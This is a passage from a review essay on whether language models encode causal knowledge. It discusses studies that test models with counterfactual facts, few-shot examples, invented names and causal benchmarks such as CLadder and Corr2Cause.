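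They also kept the names and reversed every arrow. GPT-4's F1 score for finding direct causes was 0.58 on the reversed insurance graph, compared with 0.75 when the variables had random labels. On the intensive care graph it was 0.50, compared with 0.66. If GPT-4 had known only which variables go together, reversing the arrows should not have lowered its scores, because the same pairs were still connected. This is some evidence that it had learned which way the arrows normally point, and that this knowledge affected its answers without any worked examples. For finding direct effects, however, GPT-4 did better on both reversed graphs than with random labels. GPT-4 also had further training after pretraining, so the result can't show which stage the knowledge came from.

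Models can also get the direction of non-causal relations wrong. In pilot tests, Axelsson and Skantze found that ChatGPT often confused who was whose mother or child when the label was just "Mother" or "Child", and that human annotators did too. They changed the labels to "Has mother" and "Has child". Yuan and Färber report that both of their models reversed a relation between accuracy and correlation analysis in an AGENDA graph. A model that reverses a causal arrow may therefore have trouble with directed relations in general, not just causal ones. Only a non-causal comparison that scores direction could distinguish a general problem from a causal one.

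### Familiar facts and contamination

WebNLG had been public for years when Phatak and colleagues ran their study, and GPT-3's training data may have included some of it. The study's annotators wrote new sentences for the causal maps, so contamination could have raised GPT-3's zero-shot score only on WebNLG. The training data might have contained the reference texts themselves, or so much other text about the same facts that they were easier to express.

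Axelsson and Skantze tested the second possibility with new data. They took 70 small graphs about people from Wikidata, a public database of facts, each with seven triples. They then made two altered copies of each graph, keeping its structure and relations but changing the entities. The counterfactual copy used other real entities of the same type, so a real person might have somebody else's birthplace. The fictional copy used names that GPT-3 had invented. ChatGPT wrote a text for each graph, and the researchers checked whether the text stated, omitted or contradicted each triple.

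| | Stated | Omitted | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 471 | 2 | 17 |
| Counterfactual | 470 | 8 | 12 |
| Fictional | 468 | 13 | 9 |

ChatGPT expressed about 96% of the triples correctly in every condition. Familiarity seems to have changed the kind of error more than the number, with more contradictions when the facts were real and more omissions when they were fictional. The difference between the three rows was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but the test treated the 490 triples in each row as independent, even though each text contained seven of them. The number of texts with added information was also similar, at 12 of 70 for factual graphs, 10 for counterfactual ones and 9 for fictional ones. Many of the additions were unfounded statements that somebody was "survived by" a relative.

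This makes it less likely that WebNLG's zero-shot lead came from familiar facts, at least if GPT-3 behaved like ChatGPT. It doesn't rule out contamination by the reference texts. A model that had memorised the annotators' phrasing would have a higher ROUGE-L without expressing more triples.

A 2024 competition applied the same idea to WebNLG. *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation* (Sedoc, Mille and colleagues, 2025) describes its six English test sets. Three were based on DBpedia facts like those in WebNLG and three on newly collected Wikidata facts, and each group had a factual, a counterfactual and a fictional version. In the paper's example, the factual triple gives Barack Obama's birth year as 1961, the counterfactual one gives that year to Lady Gaga, and the fictional one gives 4397 as the birth year of an invented person, Wonyer Lator. People rated 180 texts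 per system and test set on a scale from 1 to 7.

The published averages can be used to estimate roughly how much the altered facts lowered each system's ratings. The table gives ratings for leaving nothing out. The second column is calculated from the average over all six test sets and the average over the two factual ones.

| | Factual | Altered (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| SaarLST (prompted Mixtral with retrieved examples) | 5.99 | 5.84 |
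| RDFpyrealb (hand-written rules) | 5.60 | 5.56 |
| OSU CompLing (fine-tuned Llama 2, 7 billion parameters) | 4.99 | 4.60 |

RDFpyrealb is a useful control because it contains no language model, so a false fact, such as a wrong birth year for Lady Gaga, can't be harder for it to express than a true one. Its small drop of about 0.04 therefore probably reflects the raters or chance. SaarLST's ratings fell by about 0.15, which is small on a seven-point scale, and OSU CompLing's fell by about 0.39. SaarLST also did better on the new Wikidata facts than on the WebNLG-style ones, with average ratings of 6.03 and 5.75. If it relied on having seen WebNLG, we would expect the reverse, unless the new graphs were easier. Jobanputra and Demberg (2025), who built SaarLST, report that it ranked first on all four of the competition's human evaluation criteria. Its prompts contained examples, so its results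 don't show what a model can do without them.

The effect is smaller still in recent models. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, asked nine open models, including Qwen3.5 122B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, to describe facts about Czech and Slovak life in four languages. They expected more mistakes on counterfactual facts because such facts conflict with what a model has learned. For 912 facts or groups of facts that had all three versions, the average faithfulness score, on a scale from 1 to 5, was only 0.049 lower for counterfactual inputs than for factual ones. Telling the models to treat the input as authoritative made almost no difference.

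Another language model, Kimi K3, gave those scores, and its biases were larger than the effect. It scored outputs for factual inputs 0.35 points higher than human annotators did, but those for counterfactual inputs only 0.16 points higher. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which agreed less well with the annotators, put the penalty for counterfactual inputs at 0.177 on the same texts. Anyone who had used only DeepSeek might have concluded that the models were much worse at expressing counterfactual facts than factual ones.

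Some errors show a model using its own knowledge instead of the input. When an input gave the date of the Battle of White Mountain as 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the correct year. Such cases were rare, and so were reversed relations, which the judge found in less than 1% of the texts from models with more than 100 billion parameters and about 3% of those from the smallest models. So current large models can usually put a directed relation into words even when the fact is new to them. However, the study covered ordinary factual relations and included no causal graphs.

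### Rebuilding the causal graph from the text

A direct way to test whether a text expresses a causal graph is to ask people who haven't seen the graph to draw one from the text. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this in *iTAG* as part of their work on producing realistic texts with known causal graphs, for testing software that extracts causes from text. They generated random graphs with 3 to 10 variables and had language models describe them. Eleven trained annotators marked the direct causal links in each text, and a majority vote decided which links to keep. The researchers then compared the result with the original graph and computed an F1 score.

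Their simple baseline asked Claude Opus 4.1 to turn the whole graph into text in one step. Its F1 score fell from about 0.78 for graphs with three variables to about 0.52 for those with ten. Hand-written templates such as "[A] results in [B]" scored 1.00, as they should, but readers easily recognised them as artificial. The researchers' own method, iTAG, scored at least 0.95 at every size. The results were similar with other models:

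| | Baseline, 3 variables | Baseline, 10 variables | iTAG, 3 variables | iTAG, 10 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The baseline's task was unusual because its variables had abstract names such as s₁ and s₂, but the output still had to be natural prose. Phatak and colleagues gave GPT-3 real concepts, so the baseline's low scores are weak evidence about whether models can express causal relations without examples in the task they studied.

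iTAG first chooses real concepts for the variables. A language model proposes a set, such as study, talent, knowledge, skill and success, and another model judges whether each concept would plausibly cause the others in the way the graph requires. The first model then replaces concepts that don't fit. Only after this does a model write the text, in a single step and from a prompt that contains instructions but no worked examples. So a 2025 model could describe a causal graph of ten real concepts well enough for readers to recover almost all of it, without first seeing how somebody else had done it.

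The choice of concepts probably made this easier for both the model and the annotators. If the text mentions study and knowledge, an annotator may mark an arrow from one to the other even where the wording is vague. The annotators were told to mark only links that the text supported, but people find it hard to ignore common sense. When GPT-5 Pro chose concepts once, without checking and replacing them, it scored 0.54 on ten variables, only slightly above the baseline's 0.48. This suggests that much of iTAG's success came from picking concepts whose real causal relations match the graph.

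The test also ignored polarity. The annotators marked only which concepts cause which, so a text that wrongly claimed that study reduces knowledge could still have scored perfectly. Wang and colleagues also had no fact graphs for comparison, so we can't tell whether causal relations were harder to express than other relations. But their method of scoring a text by what readers can recover from it avoids most of the problems with ROUGE-L, and it would work equally well for polarity or non-causal relations.

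### A comparison that would isolate causality

The studies with altered facts keep the relations the same and change the entities. A test of causality should instead keep the concepts, the format and the approximate text length the same, and change only what the relation means.

For example, a model could receive an input in which an arrow marked "minus" runs from "stress" to "sleep". With causal instructions, "plus" would mean that the first thing increases the second, and "minus" that it decreases it. With non-causal instructions, the words would be titles of chapters in a handbook, "plus" would mean that the first chapter praises the second, and "minus" that it criticises it. A good causal text would be "More stress means less sleep", and a good non-causal one "The stress chapter criticises the sleep chapter". The input is the same in both versions, and both relations have a direction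 and two possible values. The value in one direction doesn't determine the value in the other, since a chapter can criticise another that praises it.

Readers who had not seen the input would then mark which concept acts on which, and whether the relation is positive or negative. The score would be the share of texts for which they get both right, with direction and polarity also reported separately. To stop readers from relying on common sense, half of the causal arrows should contradict it, for example by having stress improve sleep. A language model could do the marking if it disagreed with human readers equally often in both versions. Checking only its overall agreement with people would not be enough, as the disagreement between Kimi and DeepSeek shows.

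If GPT-3 understood other relations but not causal ones, it would score lower on the causal version than on the non-causal one when given no examples, and a few examples would close the gap. If examples raised both scores equally, they would mainly be teaching the notation or the expected style. If GPT-3 did as well on the causal version as on the non-causal one without examples, the comparison would not support the claim that it lacks a grasp of causality.

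Hiding the plus or minus would remove the answer from the input and turn this into a test of knowledge. The model would have no basis for deciding whether the stress chapter praises or criticises the sleep chapter, so it should get about half of those right by guessing. A score well above half on causal arrows that run in the expected way would show that it already had some knowledge of the relations. Separating the effect of pretraining from that of later training would require testing a model both straight after pretraining and in its released version.

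The experiment would not need to be very large. Suppose readers recover 90% of the non-causal relations and 85% of the causal ones. If we treat the items as independent, about 680 in each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The obesity and suicide maps together have 1,123 arrows, which is more than this requires.

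## Whether a few examples teach causality or bring it out

Phatak and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 can learn causality from very little data, because three examples worked nearly as well as hundreds. But the same result could mean that GPT-3 had little left to learn. Three examples are probably too few to teach causality, though they could be enough to show a model that already encodes it what kind of answer to write.

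### What three pairs can convey

In one pair from the suicide map, the cause is "ACEs of parents" (adverse childhood experiences, such as abuse), the effect is "parental risk factors", and the tag marks an increase. The human-written sentence is "More ACEs of parents increases parental risk factors." From this pair, a model could learn to write one short, plain sentence, leave out the markers, put the cause first, and express the tag as "increases". All of this helps with the other items in the dataset, but none of it concerns what causes what.

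The pairs also contain some causal facts, but very few. Each pair covers a loop-free part of the map with at most four nodes, and so at most six arrows. Three pairs therefore contain at most 18 of the suicide map's 946 arrows, or less than 2%.

The examples can't explain why a model correctly describes an arrow that has no tag and isn't among them, such as the one from "consumption of fruits and vegetables" to "obesity". A second, imaginary map could be identical except that eating them increases obesity. If the three examples leave out this arrow, both maps produce the same prompt, so the model is equally likely to write "increases" for either. If it is usually right about the real map, it must usually be wrong about the imaginary one. Its success on the real map must therefore come from pretraining or from the wording of the labels.

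Examples can still raise the average score by showing which polarity is more common. If 80% of a map's arrows were increases, a model that always wrote "increases" would get 80% of polarities right even if it encoded nothing about obesity. A good test would therefore measure accuracy on decreases separately.

The published scores give a rough idea of how much of the benefit came from format and style. When the inputs had no tags, three examples raised Davinci's ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the human sentence, by 0.115 on the obesity map and 0.100 on the suicide map. Learning what the tags mean can't explain these gains. With tags, the gains were 0.153 and 0.247, and the extra improvement may partly reflect learning to read the tags.

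These figures are uncertain because they may depend on which examples the prompt included. The pseudocode from Phatak and colleagues draws three random pairs once and puts the same three before every test item. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) cites research identifying the choice of examples as the most important influence on this kind of learning. An unlucky draw might explain why Curie, the second-largest model, scored 0.547 on the suicide map with tags and three examples, but 0.612 without tags.

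### Examples as evidence about the kind of text

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) explains in-context learning, which is learning from examples in a prompt, as inference about what kind of document the prompt comes from. A short biography often gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. If a prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", the first two sentences indicate that a nationality should come next. They don't contain Curie's nationality, so the model must have learned "Polish" in pretraining.

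Xie and colleagues call the hidden type of document a concept, and write the model's prediction as an average over concepts:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept).

Examples change the second factor, the probability of each concept given the prompt. Suppose a model initially gives a 1% probability to the idea that a line of markers and phrases calls for a causal sentence, and 99% to the idea that more markers should follow. If each example is 20 times as likely under the first idea, the probability of that idea rises to 17% after one example, 80% after two and 99% after three. The model's output would improve greatly, although its knowledge of causes hadn't changed.

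Xie and colleagues prove that the model's error falls to the lowest possible level as the number of examples grows. They assume that the pretraining data included the right concept and that each example contains enough evidence of it to outweigh the confusion caused by stringing unrelated examples together.

They tested the theory by training small networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text. Each document came from one of five concepts, random processes that differed in which tokens tended to follow which. Accuracy rose with the number of examples and with their length. But when the examples came from five new concepts, in-context learning failed. In some settings, the networks did worse with a few examples than with none, possibly because of the prompt's unusual format.

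If GPT-3 works this way, its rapid improvement after three examples is evidence against Phatak and colleagues' conclusion. A model that had learned nothing in pretraining about putting causal relations into words should have gained little from three examples.

Later work weakens this argument. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes research in which networks also generalised to kinds of function absent from pretraining. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models break a rule of Bayesian learning: when the order of examples carries no information, a learner's current prediction must equal the average of the predictions it might make after seeing the next example. By contrast, *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) argues that the way models adapt to reversed labels is consistent with Bayesian learning. Examples could still bring out existing knowledge even if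 models don't follow Bayes' rule exactly.

### Wrong answers in the examples

If examples mainly show a model which task to do, wrong answers in the examples should do little harm. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* on 26 datasets with six language models, the largest being Davinci. They usually put 16 examples in the prompt, and compared using correct answers in those examples with using answers picked at random from the available options.

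Replacing the correct answers in the examples with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points for nearly all models. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks. One of the datasets was COPA, the everyday causal questions on which GPT-4 later did well. A typical question is whether somebody coughed because they inhaled smoke or because they lowered their voice, so a random answer could show the model a false cause.

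Other changes to the examples lowered scores more. Replacing their texts with unrelated sentences from the news usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. When the models chose answers in the ordinary way, replacing the answer options with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points. With examples that no longer paired texts with answers, the models did about as well as with no examples, or worse.

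Min and colleagues infer that pretraining can give a model an ability that a simple zero-shot test doesn't reveal. If they are right, Davinci's zero-shot score isn't a reliable measure of what it had encoded. But averages over many datasets hide some larger effects, such as a loss of nearly 14 points for one model on financial news. The experiments also covered only tasks with a fixed set of answers, not tasks that involve writing sentences.

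### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish between recognising a familiar task and learning a new connection between inputs and answers. They tested both on 16 classification datasets, with 8, 16 or 32 examples. To test recognition, they gave the examples random answers, so there was no connection to learn and any success had to come from recognising the task. To test learning, they removed the task description and replaced meaningful answers with arbitrary symbols, randomly reassigned for each prompt. Positive film reviews might be labelled "1" and negative ones "0" in one prompt, for example.

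Even the smallest models could recognize the task, but recognition improved little with model size or more examples. Given eight examples with random answers, Ada, the smallest GPT-3 model, scored about 10 points above chance. Learning arbitrary labels improved with both model size and more examples. With 16 examples, Davinci did as well with arbitrary labels as with normal ones.

Phatak and colleagues used the same four GPT-3 models, but their results with causal maps don't clearly favor recognition or learning. They gave the models three examples, fewer than any number that Pan and colleagues tried, which suggests recognition. Yet Davinci gained much more from those examples than the smaller models did, which looks more like learning. With tags, no smaller model gained more than 0.108 in ROUGE-L on either map. Davinci may have learned a new connection between a tag and a verb, which is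 a fact about notation. Larger models may also be better at copying a style.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that apparent learning could be an advanced form of recognition, in which a model connects the pattern in the examples to something from pretraining. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that recognition and learning compete during pretraining, and that models in which they compete more tend to do worse at in-context learning. A model's response to examples may therefore depend on how its pretraining went as well as on its size.

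### Causal tasks where examples help little or unevenly

Examples don't always help with causal tasks. In *On the Limitations of Zero-Shot Classification of Causal Relations by LLMs*, Kanjirangat, Antonucci and Zaffalon (2024) had a model classify 3,061 sentences from medical abstracts by whether they stated a direct causal relation, a conditional one (as in "may delay"), a correlation or no relation.

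Without examples, GPT-3.5 had an F1 score of 0.37. Adding a list of typical words, such as "associated with" for correlations and "might" for conditional causes, raised it to 0.51. When the prompt also included about two examples of each class, the score was 0.50. With 500 examples and no word list, it was 0.43, although that prompt also had a different format. BERT, a much smaller model, scored 0.81 after fine-tuning on the same 500 examples, and 0.87 with more training data. Two versions of Falcon, an open model, scored 0.27 and 0.38 without examples.

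BERT's lead isn't good evidence that it understood causality better, because fine-tuning can teach a model the annotators' conventions. For example, the annotators labelled "The presence of an in situ stent did not interfere with surgery" as direct causal, presumably because it makes a claim about an effect. GPT-3.5 answered "no relation", which is a sensible reading. A short list of words can convey some of these conventions more efficiently than hundreds of examples.

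Susanti and Holsmoelle (2025), in *Prompting or Fine-tuning?*, also found that fine-tuning did better than prompting. To check causal graphs against published text, they asked models whether a sentence supported a causal link between two things. The table gives the best F1 score for each method, as a percentage. The prompted models were from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 generation, and the fine-tuned ones included versions of BERT.

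| | No examples | 5 to 20 examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes and diseases | 64.2 | 57.0 | 83.9 |
| Drugs | 67.4 | 53.1 | 87.9 |
| Pairs of genes | 42.3 | 34.3 | 55.1 |
| General text | 80.8 | 64.6 | 96.8 |

The best prompt with examples did worse than the best one without them on every dataset. Part of the difference may come from the wording of the instructions, because the researchers tried three wordings without examples and only one with them. On the drug data, the best prompt without examples found 93% of the causal links, but only 53% of the links it reported were correct. With five examples, every reported link was correct, but the model found only 38% of the causal links. The examples seem to have changed how readily the model answered "causal" more than they reduced what it knew.

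Susanti and Färber (2024), in *Knowledge Graph Structure as Prompt*, used the same four kinds of data but gave every model 16 examples. They put the examples in GPT-3.5's prompt and fine-tuned three smaller models on them. The table compares the F1 scores with those from fine-tuning on all the training data.

| | Genes and diseases | Drugs | Pairs of genes | General text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, 16 in prompt | 65.5 | 68.9 | 62.6 | 67.5 |
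| RoBERTa, 16 | 76.8 | 73.9 | 52.0 | 67.2 |
| RoBERTa, all | 88.2 | 90.7 | 61.5 | 91.6 |
| BLOOMZ, 16 | 77.6 | 66.1 | 61.7 | 66.6 |
| BLOOMZ, all | 71.3 | 86.7 | 60.7 | 71.3 |
| T5, 16 | 72.7 | 69.6 | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| T5, all | 82.6 | 88.8 | 50.0 | 79.4 |

On the gene-pair dataset, BLOOMZ and T5 with 16 examples matched or beat the same models trained on the full dataset. On the drug dataset, all three small models did far worse with 16 examples than with full training. So whether a few examples are enough depends on the dataset, even when the task is always to judge whether a text supports a causal link.

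Some of these scores also need less skill than they suggest. On general text, GPT-3.5 found 97% of the causal links, but only 52% of its "causal" answers were right. If half the pairs were causal, a program that always answered "causal" would have an F1 score of

2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67,

which is about what GPT-3.5 got. In the study by Susanti and Holsmoelle, 15 examples had the opposite result on general text, with every reported link correct but fewer than half of the links found. Similar numbers of examples can evidently push related models towards very different habits of answering.

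Susanti and Färber mainly wanted to see whether adding facts from databases to the small models' input would help, such as a chain of relations connecting a gene to prostate cancer. The largest improvement they report over ordinary fine-tuning on 16 examples is 15.1 points, when T5's score on pairs of genes rose from 55.5 to 70.6. But a different training method raised that score to 69.3 without the extra facts, so the facts added only 1.3 points. Across all models and datasets, the best version with added facts scored between 0.2 points lower and 5.5 points higher than that method.

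### Tests that could separate teaching from elicitation

A useful test would reverse the polarity in the examples. The prompt would show three untagged arrows, each with a sentence stating the opposite of the truth, and the model would have to describe a new one. Suppose it gets 80% of polarities right after correct examples. If the reversal has no effect, it will still get about 80% right. If it reverses every answer, it will get 20% right, which it could do only if it had learned the rule from the examples and already encoded most of the true polarities.

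Researchers have run this test on ordinary classification tasks. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% accuracy to 22.5% when all the examples had reversed labels. The original GPT-3 models, including Davinci, fell only to about chance, because they stopped giving the usual answers but didn't adopt the reversed ones, even with 16 examples of each class. Three examples therefore seem unlikely to teach Davinci a rule that contradicts what it learned in pretraining. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) also found that reversed labels usually made models significantly worse, so examples do more than identify the task.

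Phatak and colleagues didn't try examples with reversed causal claims. Min and colleagues left text generation to future work because a randomly chosen output would differ from a correct one in other ways besides accuracy. Causal maps avoid this problem because changing "increases" to "decreases" reverses the claim without changing the rest of the sentence.

Another test would replace the concepts with invented ones. A model would have no training data on whether blaonges increase or decrease golonekes, so without a tag it could only answer at random or follow the more common polarity. With a tag, it could use the notation to express the relation. If examples improved tagged sentences about invented concepts as much as those about obesity, the improvement wouldn't depend on knowledge of real causes. In a related test, Pan and colleagues replaced the answers with arbitrary labels but kept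 the inputs familiar. The invented-word questions that GPT-4 answered without examples tested causal chains, not polarity.

Non-causal examples in the same format would show how much of the benefit comes from the format alone. The prompt could contain three WebNLG facts written with the causal maps' markers, followed by a causal arrow. A simpler version would use examples from the suicide map to test on the obesity map, and vice versa. These examples would show the model the notation and the annotators' style but reveal almost nothing about the causes in the test. In the closest existing experiment, Min and colleagues saw performance drop when they used unrelated news sentences, which suggests that the topic of the examples matters too.

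Several researchers described the format in instructions instead of showing examples. Axelsson and Skantze had given GPT-3 a few examples of turning facts into sentences for an earlier system, but instructions were enough for ChatGPT. *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (2024) asked GPT-4o to express one causal link at a time in one or two sentences, naming both concepts and following on from the previous link. In iTAG, Wang and colleagues listed the required causal links, banned additional concepts and discouraged direct causal claims about any other pair. The models made few structural errors under these instructions, and repeatedly checking and rewriting the text helped only slightly.

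These later models had all been trained further after pretraining, so their success doesn't show what Davinci could have done with better instructions. A test would give the same pretrained model the same arrows in three separate prompts, one with a bare instruction, one with a full description of the notation, and one with examples. If the description worked as well as the examples, Davinci's low zero-shot score would mostly be due to an unclear request.

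## Whether success survives when familiar content is removed

We can test what a model already encodes by changing the examples in its prompt or by changing what the question is about. A model that answers from stored causal facts can only guess when the things in a question are invented. If a question reverses a familiar fact, the model should do worse than guessing, because it will keep giving the real-world answer. Questions about events after its training should also be harder for it, unless the events closely resemble older ones. A model that applies a rule to the facts in the question should do equally well in all of these cases.

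This reasoning holds only if the question contains everything the answer depends on. Otherwise, removing the familiar content also removes the answer.

### Questions that supply their own facts

Zhijing Jin and colleagues released CLadder in 2023, a program that generates yes-or-no questions at all three of Pearl's levels. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), each question starts from a causal graph, software calculates the answer, and a template turns the problem into English. A model has to work out the causal structure from the wording and then apply the right calculation.

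Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, reprint an item about a drug treatment. Among patients not assigned to the treatment, 18% take all their assigned drugs and 30% have freckles. Among those assigned to it, 59% take them all and 29% have freckles. Does taking the drugs increase the chance of freckles? An unobserved factor may influence both who takes the drugs and who gets freckles, so comparing takers with non-takers could mislead. But suppose that assignment affects freckles only by getting more people to take the drugs, and that the drugs work the same way for everyone. The effect is then the change in freckles divided by the change in drug-taking:

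(0.29 − 0.30) / (0.59 − 0.18) ≈ −0.024.

The drugs slightly lower the chance of freckles, so the answer is no.

In the original tests, GPT-4 got 62% of CLadder's questions right and the first LLaMA model got 44%, while guessing would give 50%. CLadder also has versions with invented words and with causal links that contradict common sense. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jin's team found invented words made essentially no difference.

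*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tests models on Corr2Cause, a dataset that removes familiar content by using letters as variables. A small item built from its templates would state that A, B and C are the only variables, that A and B each correlate with C, and that A is independent of B. The model has to judge whether it follows that A directly causes C.

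We can sometimes tell whether A causes C from correlations alone, without knowing what the letters stand for. Suppose A, B and C are the only variables, and A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other. If C caused either of them, A and B would be correlated through C, so A and B must both cause C. Now suppose that A and B are correlated but become independent once we know C. Three graphs fit that description (A → C → B, B → C → A, and C causing both), and A causes C in only one of them, so we can't conclude that A causes C.

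The models of 2023 did badly on Corr2Cause. Only about 15% of the conclusions in the test set follow from their premises, so a program that accepted every conclusion, as GPT-3 Curie did, would get an F1 score of 0.264. GPT-4 scored 0.291, and the best of the 17 models, a version of BART trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, scored 0.334. Fine-tuning on Corr2Cause raised one model's score to 0.947, but it fell to 0.679 when the researchers renamed the variables from A, B and C to Z, Y and X.

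### Questions about newer events

Chi and colleagues think that language models can retrieve causal knowledge (level-1 reasoning) but not derive anything new (level-2). To test this, they built CausalProbe-2024 from BBC and Guardian articles published between January and April 2024, after the training cutoffs of all four models they tested. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn the articles into multiple-choice questions, each with a short background passage. For the easy version, it imitated an existing set of causal questions. For the hard version, it extracted causes and effects from a summary of each article and made up false ones as wrong answers.

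The table gives the percentage of correct answers without examples. COPA's text dates from before 2011. The text behind e-CARE, another set of everyday causal questions, dates from before 2020. CausalNet is more recent, and ChatGPT wrote its questions.

| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 75.2 | 93.7 | 94.8 | 99.1 |
| e-CARE | 68.4 | 77.8 | 81.4 | 86.1 |
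| CausalNet | 67.3 | 85.7 | 89.7 | 93.3 |
| CausalProbe, easy | 61.6 | 71.5 | 73.2 | 75.8 |
| CausalProbe, hard | 56.5 | 65.2 | 67.1 | 69.2 |

All four models did worst on the news questions. Chi and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the newness of the text, reasoning that news is close to everyday life and uses few specialist terms. But three of the four models did better on CausalNet than on the older e-CARE, so scores don't simply fall as the text gets newer. How the questions are written clearly matters too, since scores on the easy and hard versions of CausalProbe differ by five to seven points even though both use the same articles. The obvious control would be to run the same procedure on articles from, say, 2019, which the models had probably seen.

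Chi and colleagues also ran a statistical check to confirm that the articles were new to the two Llama models, but the result seems to suggest the opposite. The news questions had lower negative log-likelihoods than the older benchmarks. They read this as a sign of newness, but it means that the models found the text more predictable. The publication dates are better evidence that the articles were new.

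In a third version of CausalProbe, a question could have up to four right answers. All the models struggled to pick exactly the right set. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 75% and Claude 3 Opus about 85% when missing answers were allowed but wrong ones were not. So these two models more often overlooked a true cause than accepted a false one.

### Names replaced by placeholders

Yu and Zhou kept CLadder's questions and numbers but replaced the variables' names with X₁, X₂ and so on. This change should not affect the accuracy of a model that works from the stated structure. They tested five open models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters and nine larger ones, including versions of Llama 4, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2. They also replaced the nouns in e-CARE and in CRASS, the set of counterfactual questions on which GPT-4 had done well. The table gives average percentages of correct answers. Its CLadder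 rows cover only questions about interventions.

| | Original names | Placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| CLadder, smaller models | 61.8 | 54.2 |
| CLadder, larger models | 64.2 | 57.5 |
| CRASS, smaller models | 74.8 | 47.8 |
| CRASS, larger models | 91.6 | 62.0 |
| e-CARE, smaller models | 68.3 | 57.2 |
| e-CARE, larger models | 81.1 | 63.0 |

The large drops on CRASS and e-CARE are weak evidence about reasoning, because those questions don't include the facts needed to answer them. Suppose the question is whether butter melted because someone turned on the oven or the light. With placeholders, the question becomes whether X₁ melted because someone turned on X₂ or X₃, and even a perfect reasoner could only guess.

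CLadder is the fairer test, and its results fit the view that models rely on familiar facts. Among the smaller models, scores fell most on topics about which people have strong causal beliefs, such as vaccines (21 points) and smoking (12 points). Scores on questions about water rose by 9 points.

But some of the renamed questions no longer make sense. In the freckles item as printed, "freckles" becomes X₃ in the figures, but the final question asks about the chance of X₂, which stands for "treatment". In another item, "drinking coffee" becomes "X₂ coffee" while "drink coffee" is unchanged, so the reader has to guess that they mean the same thing. Yu and Zhou chose these examples because the model's confidence fell furthest on them, so they may not be typical. But they are supposed to be the clearest cases of a model doing worse without familiar words, and a careful person might do worse on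 them too. Yu and Zhou acknowledge that some of the phrases are ungrammatical but doubt that this is the main cause of the drop.

CLadder's own invented words avoid this problem because the software puts them into well-formed sentences. On intervention questions with invented words, three of the five smaller models scored near chance, and the other two mostly gave the same answer to every question. This is better evidence that small models depend on familiar names. Placeholders caused no further drop on these questions, a result Yu and Zhou put more weight on, but scores already at chance had almost no room to fall. The smaller models also had almost no room to fall on association questions, where they averaged 51% with the original names.

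The models also had to answer in one word, without writing out any working. Few people could do the freckles calculation that way. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, lost only 3.2 points on CLadder, though about a fifth of its responses contained no usable answer.

### High scores in 2026 and the shortcuts behind them

Newer models do far better on CLadder. In a study from October 2026, Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions with the original software. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 56% right, GPT-4 got 71%, and GPT-5.5 got 95% when it could reason before answering. GPT-5.5 did about as well on the older CLadder questions with invented words (94%) and on those that contradict common sense (95%). We would expect this from a model that applies a rule, and it is very different from what Yu and Zhou found in weaker models.

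Clarke and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion, because CLadder's questions allow shortcuts. In one item, the probability of an alarm ringing is 42% for people who don't drink coffee and 66% for those who do, and the question is whether coffee increases the chance of ringing. A program can answer by comparing the two numbers and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease". The same method works for nearly all questions about average treatment effects, even those that list seven probabilities.

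To see how well such tricks work, the researchers trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees. It used only features such as the question's length, whether certain words appeared, and which of two probabilities was larger. It got 87% of answers right. Clarke and colleagues think newer language models have probably seen CLadder questions in training and learned similar patterns.

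Their own figures fit that explanation less well for some kinds of question. The table gives percentages of correct answers.

| | Random forest | GPT-5.5, no reasoning | GPT-5.5, reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 86.8 | 81.4 | 94.7 | 93.5 |
| Average treatment effect | 96.8 | 96.2 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Collider bias | 100.0 | 56.9 | 94.5 | 69.7 |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6 | 70.1 | 94.0 | 93.4 |

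A collider is a variable with two separate causes. In CLadder's questions about collider bias, the right answer depends only on whether the question is phrased as one thing affecting another or not affecting it. This is the easiest pattern in the set to learn, and the random forest answered every one of these questions correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest model in the study, got only 70% of them right, which would be surprising if it had learned the patterns peculiar to CLadder.

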